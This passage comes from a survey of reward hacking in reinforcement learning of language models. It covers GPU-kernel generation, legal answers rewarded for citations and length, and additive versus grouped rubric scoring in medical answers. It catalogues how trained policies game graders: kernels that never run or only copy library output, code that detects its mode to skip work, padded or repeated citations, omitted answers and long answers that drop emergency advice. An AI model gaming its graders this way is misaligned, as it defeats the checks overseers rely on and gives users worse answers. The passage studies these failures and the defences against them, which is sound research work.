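| Ghost optimization | Calls the kernel only in a branch that never executes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unused output | Runs the kernel and discards the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
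| Identity kernel | Has the library compute the answer and the kernel copy it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A keyword rule stops only the first of these. Tehrani and colleagues added a check called static reachability analysis, which examines the code without running it:

1. Parse the program into a syntax tree and list the functions that are Triton or CUDA kernels. (A comment containing `@triton.jit` would not count.)
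2. Start from the class that the grader will run, and collect every name that it refers to.
3. Look up the functions and classes with those names, collect the names that they refer to in turn, and continue until there are no new ones.
4. Give zero reward unless at least one kernel is on the resulting list.

This check catches the forgotten kernel. Its stated aim was to ensure that the program launches a kernel, but it can't guarantee that, because a ghost optimization refers to its kernel in a branch that never executes. A program also passes with just one reachable kernel, however little of the work that kernel does. Another copy of GPT-5 therefore served as a judge for the remaining hacks. Its prompt described the known types and let it flag new ones.

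With these defences in place, training raised the share of correct kernels on a single attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%. Tehrani and colleagues did not train a model without the checks, so the checks' contribution to this improvement is unknown.

### Checking that the kernel does the work

*TritonRL*, which first appeared in October 2025, provides a better measure of how much a stricter check matters. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, graded each program in stages, and a program that failed any of them earned nothing:

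1. A rule-based check looks for a kernel marked `@triton.jit`.
2. A second rule-based check looks for an actual call to the kernel and flags reliance on PyTorch's ready-made operations.
3. A judge, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, decides whether the kernel really implements the task. Its instructions forbid leaving any core computation to PyTorch, copying the input to the output, and omitting a necessary step, such as the calculation of the mean in a normalisation.
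4. The program has to compile and match the original on five random inputs.

They then scored several models with and without the checks on what the kernel does. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one of ten attempts was correct. The two versions of TritonRL learned from different teacher models before reinforcement learning, and version B also trained on more varied input sizes.

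| Model | Level 1, without checks | Level 1, with checks | Level 2, without checks | Level 2, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL, version A | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| TritonRL, version B | 88 | 88 | 37 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 | 63 | 65 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87 | 81 | 81 | 15 |

On Level 2, adding the checks moves AutoTriton from first place to last and version B of TritonRL from last to first. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability describes this kind of disagreement between scores, with the unchecked score as the proxy.

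Some of AutoTriton's drop from 94% to 1%, however, reflects a stricter criterion rather than cheating. The prompt in this evaluation told models that they could replace some operations and "leave others unchanged". A model that wrote a kernel for one step and left the convolution to PyTorch followed that instruction but broke the judge's rules. The general-purpose models in the table also lost most of their Level 2 score. The TritonRL models have an advantage too, because Woo and colleagues trained them with the same checks they used for the evaluation. They do not report how often the judge makes mistakes.

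Reinforcement learning doesn't explain every half-finished kernel either. Woo and colleagues found a program in KernelBook, a public collection of training examples, in which PyTorch does the convolution and the Triton kernel only adds a constant to each channel. KernelLLM, which learned from KernelBook by imitation alone, produced a valid kernel on only 3% of Level 2 tasks in ten attempts.

For AutoTriton, there is better evidence that training made the model worse. Its starting model, Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, produced at least one valid kernel on 49% of Level 2 tasks, while AutoTriton did so on 11%. When Woo and colleagues trained the same starting model with their own method, it did so on 86%. The two methods also used different training examples, so the checks may not account for the whole difference.

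These results also show how little a grader can learn from the keyword. In Li and colleagues' own evaluation, 94 of AutoTriton's 100 outputs for Level 1 contained `@triton.jit`. When Woo and colleagues sampled one attempt per task, 65% were valid. The figures come from different runs with different prompts, but they allow a rough calculation. An output picked at random has a 65% chance of being valid, and one that contains the keyword has a chance of 65/94, or about 69%. Code without the keyword cannot be valid, so a grader can safely reject it. But the keyword's presence is nearly worthless as evidence of success, because most of the failures contain it too. A grader could have learned more from it before training, when more of the failures lacked it, but rewarding the keyword teaches the policy to include it whether or not the kernel does anything.

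### Recording which kernels run

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, criticised the use of a judge as imprecise and checked for hacks by running the code. Their system, released in February 2026, works as follows:

1. It modifies the part of Triton that launches kernels so that it records each kernel that runs.
2. It runs the program in both of PyTorch's modes, one for training networks and one for using them. A program can detect which mode it is in, and one policy had written code that skipped the real computation in the default mode and so appeared very fast.
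3. It marks the program incorrect if no Triton kernel runs in either mode.

A forgotten kernel and a ghost optimization both fail this check because neither runs. Liu and colleagues also trained one policy with the check and another without it, and evaluated both with the check on. Regrading finished science answers could not provide this comparison. For the policy trained without the check, the share of Level 2 programs that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped improving after about 50 training steps. The policy trained with the check kept improving and reached a higher share.

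In a larger, 14-billion-parameter model trained with the check, the share of hacks on Level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3%. On Level 1, the share was 1.7%, compared with roughly 10% for AutoTriton. These figures count only hacks the check can detect. A kernel that copies its input runs, so the recorder alone would accept it.

The same is true of a kernel that does a trivial part of the job. In one program that passed, the policy had written a kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch, so the kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the GPU time. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. A correct program already earned 1 plus its speed relative to PyTorch, capped at 3. In response to lazy optimization, they added a third term, the fraction of GPU time spent in the program's own kernels. This was nearly zero for the lazy program and 0.86 for a better one that fused most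 of the operations. They also discarded most training samples in which this fraction was low.

Rewarding a kernel for the GPU time it takes up could favor slow kernels. Liu and colleagues argue that the speed term prevents the policy from exploiting this, since it can be worth up to three times as much as the time term. On their stricter measure, the share of Level 2 programs that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% after it, compared with 9.2% for AutoTriton. The improvement comes from the whole training method, but in their training curves this measure levelled off until they added the changes based on GPU time.

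Even the better program left a convolution to PyTorch, because Nvidia's convolution code is very hard to beat. Under the judge's rules in *TritonRL*, that would be cheating. The two standards give very different results. Liu and colleagues' check accepted 30.6% of AutoTriton's Level 2 programs as both correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, while Woo and colleagues found a correct program for only 1% of the tasks in ten attempts. Before anyone can build a grader, a designer has to decide how much of the work the kernel must do.

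### What the tests still miss

All of these checks rely on sound correctness tests, but those tests have had faults too. KernelBench originally ran the PyTorch program first, so the candidate could receive the same memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the output could then pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the candidate first. Tehrani and colleagues removed problems that a program could solve by filling the output with a constant.

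By 2026, graders could catch most kernels that never run, but a kernel that runs and passes its tests may still be unusable. In *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) took 31 tasks from changes developers had made to widely used AI software, including PyTorch. They put each generated kernel into the software and ran a full language model with it. On average, the five models they tested passed all unit tests on 43.23% of tasks. Only 18.71% of attempts also preserved the language model's accuracy and came within 2% of the speed of the developers' version.

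An honest attempt can produce a kernel that is slower than an expert's or introduces small numerical errors, so the gap is not a rate of reward hacking. But a policy in training would receive full reward for such kernels if its grader ran only the unit tests. The five models date from December 2025 to March 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

Huang and colleagues argue that end-to-end tests are harder to game, because a program can improve the result only by improving the real system. But using these tests as a reward takes a lot of computation. Tehrani and colleagues graded kernels in isolation, which takes much less, and still found it worthwhile to reuse stored results. Over three weeks, about 16% of their grading requests matched a stored result, which saved 227.6 hours of computation.

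## The view that the criteria ask for the wrong thing

A grader that makes no mistakes can still reward the wrong behaviour. If a criterion gives a point for each legal case that an answer cites, a program can count the cases perfectly. Stricter judging exposed the empty science answers, but it would not help here because the count is already correct. On this view, the criterion is at fault because it rewards a sign of expertise instead of completion of the task.

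Such signs look sensible because they accompany good work before training starts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length: if longer answers are better on average only because informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the amplification of superficial traits the most common form of reward hacking, and notes that such traits are easier to produce than better reasoning. The idea is much older than language models. In the management classic *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) observes that people and animals find out what earns a reward and then do it, "or at least pretend to do" it.

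### Rewarding a model for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk built a reward entirely out of signs. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward took no account of that line:

r = 1.0 × C + 0.7 × T + 0.3 × W

C, T and W are the adjusted counts of citations, legal terms and words. To adjust each count, the program subtracts the average for 24 answers from the untrained model, divides by their standard deviation, and clips the result to between −3 and 3. For length, the average was 108 words and the upper limit falls at about 308, which implies a standard deviation of about 67. A 175-word answer therefore receives 0.3 for its length, and any answer over about 308 words receives 0.9. Clipping limits the reward a policy can get from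 any one feature, but the policy is still rewarded for the same features.

The trained model did much worse on 320 new questions:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of answers in the required format | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among those answers | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
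| Words per answer | 107.1 | 193.4 |

One question was about a clause in a consumer contract. The untrained model wrote "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model wrote 203 words explaining that an unlawful provision can be severed from the rest of an agreement, but did not answer the question.

Missing answers account for the whole drop in accuracy: the share of questions answered (0.109) times the accuracy on those answers (0.657) equals the overall accuracy (0.072). There is only weak evidence that the model could still do the legal reasoning and had just stopped stating its conclusions. The figure of 0.657 rests on about 35 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 79%. On a separate set of 84 questions, the trained model answered five and got one right. The untrained model was also no better than chance overall, so it had little legal reasoning skill to lose.

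### Is it really best never to answer?

Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that never answering is the optimal response to this reward. They assume that the model can write equally long text, with as many citations and legal terms, whether or not it gives an answer. The argument then has three steps:

1. The reward does not depend on the answer line, so an essay earns the same with the line or without it.
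2. A policy that does answer will sometimes write only "Answer: Yes", which earns about −1.1.
3. A policy that never answers therefore earns at least as much as one that does, and strictly more than one that sometimes answers briefly.

Step 2 requires responses that include an answer to be shorter, which contradicts the assumption that length is independent of answering. Under that assumption, the argument establishes only something close to a tie. A policy that writes a long essay and then answers earns slightly more than one that writes the essay and stops, because the two words in "Answer: Yes" add about 0.009. So the argument shows that the reward gives the model almost no reason to answer, which is a weaker claim than that leaving out the answer is best.

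The independence assumption also failed in practice. Answers were limited to 256 tokens in training and testing, but the reward for length kept rising well past that point. Answers averaged 136 tokens near the start of training, 250 over its second half, and exactly 256 by the end. Since the prompt asked for the conclusion last, a model that wrote until it ran out of space never reached it. Sahoo and Shenk argue that the limit strengthens their result, because the answer line takes up tokens that could have earned reward for length. But the words in the answer line count towards length too, so including it reduces the reward by almost nothing. Finishing early reduces it more, by about 0.19 for a model that concludes after 150 words instead of 193.

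If the model had put its answer first, the cut-off would not have removed it and the response would still have earned the full reward. Sahoo and Shenk recommend asking for the answer first and capping the length reward at a point below the limit. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of room. Testing the same model with a higher limit would help settle this, but they have not done so.

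### Length or vocabulary?

Length changed more than citations or legal terms did, relative to how much each varied between answers, even though length had the smallest weight. The way GRPO scales rewards may explain this. Before training, at most 15% of the test answers contained any citation or legal term. At that rate, at least a quarter of the groups of eight would contain none, and their answers would differ in reward only by length. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels length's weight of 0.3, just as it cancelled the size of the mention tier in the temperature example.

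Most of the extra reward came from vocabulary. The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, and the 86 extra words account for only about 0.4 of that, so citations and legal terms must have supplied most of the rest. The model did learn to use legal vocabulary for reward, but the length term probably caused most of the harm to its answers. Sahoo and Shenk trained one model once with one set of reward weights, so nobody knows what a reward for citations and legal terms alone would have done.

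They also tested several ways to detect the problem. Their Confidence Theater Score is supposed to measure how lawyerly an answer looks, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it measured little besides length. The 203-word answer about the contract scored 0.988 without a single citation or legal term. Two other measures compare the training reward with correctness. The correlation between them ended at −0.02, and the Regret Gap, which is the rise in reward without a matching rise in correctness, ended at about 1.1 points. Both measures revealed the problem, but they require the right answers, and a designer who has those can reward correctness directly. A bare correct answer earned −1.1 and the average answer late in training about 1.0, so correctness would have to add more than about 2 points for the bare answer to compete.

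The last measure checks whether citations look plausible. It accepts any case name in which each party has at least three letters, and it accepted all 12 that the program found in the trained model's answers to the 84 questions. Five of the 12 were "Boxx v. Long". Sahoo and Shenk therefore suggest rewarding only citations that appear in a database of real cases.

### Genuine citations can be worthless too

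Another experiment already included a similar check in its reward. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Chinese court cases and rewarded it for the share of its statute citations that matched a real provision in name, number and wording. Unlike Sahoo and Shenk, they rewarded the legal task itself throughout.

The model learned to raise this share by repeating genuine citations. Suppose an answer cites two real statutes and one invented one, for a score of 2/3. If it cites one of the real statutes ten more times, the score rises to 12/13, or 0.92, even though the invented statute is still there. In the experiment, the reward for genuine citations rose from 0.542 to 0.934, and the number of citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46. The score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669.

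This is stronger evidence for the view than the experiment with Qwen3-8B, because the extra citations were real, so a better check of their authenticity would not have removed the reward for repeating them. But the harm was much smaller. The model kept its legal skill, presumably because the task rewards were still on, and its answers only became repetitive. Hu and colleagues then switched off the citation reward once performance on a separate set of questions stopped improving, and went back to the best saved version of the model. This cut citations to 4.27 per answer and raised the task score to 0.681. The gain in the task score is small and comes from a single comparison.

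Designers may reward citations without intending to. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model (which predicts which of two answers an evaluator would prefer) on only the surface features of citations. It ranked the outputs of post-trained models (those fine-tuned after the initial training on text) higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Post-trained models also invented far more citations when the prompt asked for sources. But the models may just have been following that instruction, and Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training. Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven".

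OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a sharp increase in mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for a selectable "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with those words higher than other answers to the same problem. This is hard to call a grading error, because a goblin metaphor is arguably a fair example of the playful style the criterion specified. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where nothing had rewarded it.

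### When the right word is the task

Rewarding vocabulary is right for some tasks. *Why SFT learned the words but GRPO learned the rules* (Leung, 2026) describes an assistant for an industrial company that has its own short codes for equipment and settings, such as SPS for the supply air static pressure setpoint. After supervised fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 gave that code if the question included the word "tag". Without that word, it answered "SupplyAirStaticPressureSetpoint", which resembled the names in public documentation but did not exist in the company's system.

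Leung then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward of 1.0 for the right code and −0.8 for a wrong one. If the equipment was not in the scheme, the model received 1.0 for saying so and −1.0 for giving a real code that belonged to something else. A keyword rule that accepted any valid code would have rewarded that last mistake. Accuracy rose from 67.8% to 83.3%, and correct refusals for unknown equipment rose from 60% to 86.7%. These percentages would fit a test of only 90 questions, and Leung has not yet measured how much the model exploits the details of the reward.

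The difference between SPS and "Boxx v. Long" suggests testing any criterion that rewards vocabulary by asking whether an expert would accept an output that contained the correct term and nothing else. An engineer who asks for the code needs only SPS. Nobody who asks whether a contract is enforceable would accept just the name of a case, even a real and relevant one, and the word "threshold" doesn't help someone who needs a Python function. Personnel psychologists draw a similar distinction. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) reports that Wernimont and Campbell objected in 1968 to employment tests that serve as signs of how a person might behave, and recommended using samples of the work itself.

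The test can also give different results for different parts of one reward. For questions about whether something was physical or virtual, Leung's reward included credit for the right reasoning keywords, which would be no use to an engineer without the classification.

A client would reject a translated manual that used the wrong terms, however fluent it was, but would not accept a list of correctly translated terms in its place. *TAT-R1* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines rewards for translating key nouns correctly with a score for the whole translation. Its main term reward divides the number of correct matches by a total that includes the length of the output, so that padding lowers the reward. On 500 English sentences to be translated into German, the share of correctly translated terms was 53.29% before training, 54.42% after training with the whole-translation score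 alone, and 56.42% with the term rewards added. Other measures of translation quality also improved. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes using the same kind of term reward alongside scores for overall quality.

A criterion has to count wrong words against an answer, even when the words are the whole answer. The model in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) had to name the emotions a person was showing. The metric ignored synonyms, and each extra word gave the model another chance of a match, so it produced long lists of emotions. The researchers then added a length penalty.

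A criterion that fails the test may still be useful in training. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model invent 50 extra rewards for training a small model on grade-school mathematics. They added each one to the same three basic rewards, two for format and one for the correct answer. The most successful extra reward gave 3 points, the same as for a correct answer, for at least three lines of reasoning, whatever the lines contained. Nobody would accept three lines of arbitrary text as a solution, but accuracy was 0.649 with this reward and 0.438 without it.

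Some of that gain may come from better formatting, since an answer outside the required tags counted as wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues also chose the winner by its score on the test questions, which inflates that score, though hardly by 21 points. They looked for padding and found little sign of it. The model wrote about six lines on average, twice as many as it needed for full credit, and its correct solutions had more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones. Writing out the steps helps a small model reach the answer to an arithmetic problem, whereas citing a statute for the fifth time doesn't help settle a case.

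## The view that adding up points is the fault

Training on a rubric can go wrong even if every criterion is sensible and the grader applies each one correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this to the program adding up the points after grading. When points are summed, an answer can make up for missing the one decisive criterion by meeting several easy ones, which is called *compensation*.

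People who set medical exams have long dealt with this problem. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* contrasts conjunctive scoring with compensatory scoring, in which one overall score decides who passes. According to *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, a single pass mark may allow learners to pass even if they get items wrong that are essential for patient safety.

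### How a worse answer gets more points

The usual additive reward, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call explicit aggregation, is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. (Some rubrics also give negative weights to mistakes. The denominator then includes only the positive weights.)

Suppose a man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. One answer tells him to call an ambulance and says little else. Another is a long article about chest pain.

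| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | met | not met |
| Tells him not to drive himself | 5 | met | not met |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | 5 | met | met |
| Lists other possible causes | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains how to tell the causes apart | 5 | not met | not met |
| Mentions risk factors for heart disease | 5 | not met | met |
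| Names the tests a hospital would run | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains what those tests would show | 5 | not met | not met |
| Names the likely treatment | 5 | not met | met |
| **Points** | **50** | **20** | **25** |

The short answer scores 0.40 and the long one, which leaves out the ambulance, scores 0.50, so GRPO would favour the long one. The verdicts are all correct, and a doctor could defend every criterion.

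An answer could also meet all nine criteria and score 1.0 with the ambulance advice at the very end, because the reward doesn't depend on where the advice appears. One response from a model trained with additive scoring ran for 2,165 characters before it said to call 911.

A policy has an incentive to meet the easy criteria first. If it meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, its expected reward is Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ, so a given increase in pᵢ raises the reward by the same amount however hard it is to achieve. A small model may lack the clinical reasoning needed to recognise an emergency, but it can very easily list hospital tests.

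### Groups of criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a conjunctive alternative called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of the task. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i, which for a mistake means avoiding it. Group k has a weight Wₖ, the sum of its criteria's weights (ignoring minus signs), and earns it only if every qᵢ in the group is 1:

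R = Σₖ (Wₖ × the product of all qᵢ in group k) / Σₖ Wₖ

In the chest pain example, the first three criteria could form a group about urgency, worth 20 points. The next three, about causes, and the last three, about hospital care, could form groups worth 15 points each. The short answer completes the first group and still scores 0.40. The long answer completes no group, so its score drops from 0.50 to 0.

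The formula also changes what each criterion is worth to the policy. If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, it completes a group with a probability equal to the product of the group's pⱼ. Differentiating the expected reward with respect to pᵢ gives

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / Σ W) × the product of pⱼ for the other criteria in the group.

A criterion therefore counts for more when the others in its group are likely to be met. Suppose the policy names the hospital tests 90% of the time and the treatment 90% of the time, but explains what the tests would show only 10% of the time. If the points are summed, the derivative for each criterion is 5/50, or 0.10. If the criteria are grouped, it is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027 for naming the tests and 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243 for explaining what they would show.

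But grouping can weaken the incentive to meet the decisive criterion. If the policy names a heart attack 90% of the time but says not to drive only 30% of the time, the derivative for the ambulance advice is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108, compared with 0.20 under the sum.

Grouping also has no effect on faults that the criteria don't cover. If no criterion forbids a needless and risky test, an answer can recommend one without losing points. ProRubric therefore rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, a condition that reduces the group's score to zero. An answer can make up for an ordinary deduction by adding more material, but it can't recover a group's points once the failure clause applies. One training prompt came from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 criteria, with a total weight of 233, into four groups. The emergency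 group, worth 59, fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The group about possible causes, worth 118, fails if the answer gives only benign explanations or states a definitive diagnosis.

In practice, the judge reads each description and returns one verdict for the whole group, so the program never multiplies separate verdicts. Because ProRubric changes both the question the judge answers and the arithmetic, its results can't show the effect of the arithmetic alone.

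### Which words earn points

A designer can compare scoring methods before training by editing answers and grading them again. The researchers did this with an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows the average change in reward, on a 100-point scale, under additive scoring, grouping with the original criteria wording, and ProRubric.

| Edit | Additive | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
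|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A harmless paraphrase moves the reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. By that standard, naming a concrete item earned a clear reward under additive scoring, but naming the topic earned nothing. The words that earn points are the ones the rubric lists. For the car accident, "whiplash" could earn points because a criterion mentions it, but a general remark about injuries would not. The keyword rule in the temperature example rewarded general terms such as "threshold". A language model grading with a detailed rubric avoids that mistake but can still give credit for the bare name of an expected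 item.

Deleting the key advice barely lowered the score. If the effects of the two edits can be added together, an answer that drops the advice and names one item would score more than six points higher.

Grouping removed the reward for naming an item, and ProRubric's descriptions penalised the needless test. Neither heavily penalised deleting the key advice. Based on the derivative, this may be because once an answer fails a group, removing another required element from that group doesn't change the score. Conjunctive scoring seems better at discouraging padding than at penalising omissions.

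### What happened in training

The researchers then trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO, three times for each scoring method, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Coverage*, the figure papers usually report, is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that training did not use. One such criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers for both scores.

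| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, same wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Additive, half the token limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Additive, critical criteria weighted triple | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
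| Additive, strong drift penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Additive, mild drift penalty | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| ProRubric, mild drift penalty | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |
| Additive, one extra criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, one extra criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Additive scoring raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. One test message read, in full, "My baby has a fever." The policy trained with additive scoring wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 characters and met both. One of the criteria was that the referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

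Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. The way the program combines the points therefore matters, but more than 60% of the loss remained with either method. ProRubric also delayed part of the decline. In a repeat of the training, the additive policy fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, while the ProRubric policy was still at 50.3 and fell to 35.3 by step 300. The larger Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, with appropriateness of 62.5 before training, 29.5 with additive scoring and 45.8 with ProRubric.

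### Other explanations for the drop

The trained answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so length is an obvious possible cause. Halving the token limit made the answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment shows that a moderate cut doesn't help, but length may still do harm.

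Another natural remedy is to choose better weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a bad rubric for a decision memo, with 5 points for a correct filename and 1 for the recommendation. In the chest pain example, tripling the weight of the ambulance advice would put the short answer ahead, 40 points to 25 out of 70. In the experiment, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, but appropriateness did not improve, possibly because a policy can meet the heavily weighted criteria and still add everything else.

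A penalty for drifting from the starting model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning, which left coverage just 1.8 points above the untrained model's. ProRubric worked better with a mild penalty, which brought its appropriateness to 48.0 and kept more of the gain in coverage. The same penalty barely helped the additive policy.

The training data do not seem to cause the problem. Supervised fine-tuning on ready-made answers from the same rubric collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the untrained model. It also matched ProRubric on HealthBench coverage, so in medicine it did better overall than reinforcement learning with either scoring method. But it lowered the model's scores on multiple-choice questions in medicine and science.

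The results are less consistent when the judge changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared pairs of answers without seeing a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model to the additive policy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of the pairs it decided and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. But they disagreed about ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it to the untrained model in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. No physicians rated these answers, although on an older set of HealthBench labels DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another.

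The policy may have learned to satisfy a lenient judge as well as to collect easy points. The researchers rescored the answers with a model from the same family as the training judge. Before training, on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, this model accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected. After additive training, it did so on about 45%.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the problem to important failings that the rubric leaves out, and one of the experiments partly supports this. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2 even though points were still added up, nearly as high as with grouping. Some gain was to be expected, because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. Combining it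 with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, which suggests that the missing criterion and adding up points were separate problems.

### How strict should the scoring be?

Holistic scoring and a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group both did as well as ProRubric itself, so the improvement did not depend on strict conjunction. In holistic scoring, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. In all three methods, no criterion earns points on its own. Gunjal and colleagues had also obtained their best overall results with holistic scoring, and described fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle.

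*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, compares the two methods on a much larger medical model. After 200 training steps, the model trained with the sum scored higher on the hard part of HealthBench, 56.19 against 50.50 for the one trained with holistic scoring. After an adjustment for length, it scored only 3.82 against 31.94. Its answers were about twice as long and met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9%.

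Strict conjunction can even do worse than a sum. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) also object to adding criteria independently, since credit for using evidence, for example, should depend on whether the facts are right. They had a language model map such dependencies and then tried two rules. The strict rule cancelled a criterion's points if the answer failed a prerequisite, while the softer rule typically kept 20% or 60% of them, depending on the prerequisite's importance. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on three benchmarks was 66.4 for the plain sum, 64.0 for the strict rule and 72.6 for the softer one, and the order was the same with a second model. These benchmarks mostly measure something like coverage, but human raters also preferred the softer rule's answers to the sum's in 73% of comparisons, excluding ties.

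Lv and colleagues suggest that strict rules discard deserved credit when the judge makes mistakes. For example, if a judge correctly recognises each met criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all eight criteria in a group has only a 66% chance of getting credit for the group. If the points were added up instead, the answer would lose 5% of them on average. Compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable in health examinations too, according to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*. ProRubric avoids multiplying these errors by asking for one verdict per group, but that verdict is harder to get right.

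### Where the effect is weaker

The damage from additive scoring varied widely between domains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the editing test and trained a policy in each of four domains. It measured appropriateness in these domains with four general criteria, such as whether the answer avoids repetition and unhelpful material.

| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance | Change in appropriateness, additive | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric |
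|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Simply naming an item raised the reward most in medicine, where many criteria require only a mention. Science criteria typically require a derivation, and naming an item there left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Science answers still became less appropriate, apparently because the reward favoured correct but unrequested material. This problem is different from empty vocabulary, and the judges disagreed about how bad it was. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole science answers and preferred the additive policy's to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs.

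Changing the scoring while keeping the wording recovered at most 3.2 points in science, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the rewritten descriptions probably mattered more there. Writing improved even under additive scoring, and the researchers don't know why. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question and those for the other subjects 27 to 32, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric. Users also sometimes need long answers. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and additive scoring 62.9.

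### The groups are still summed

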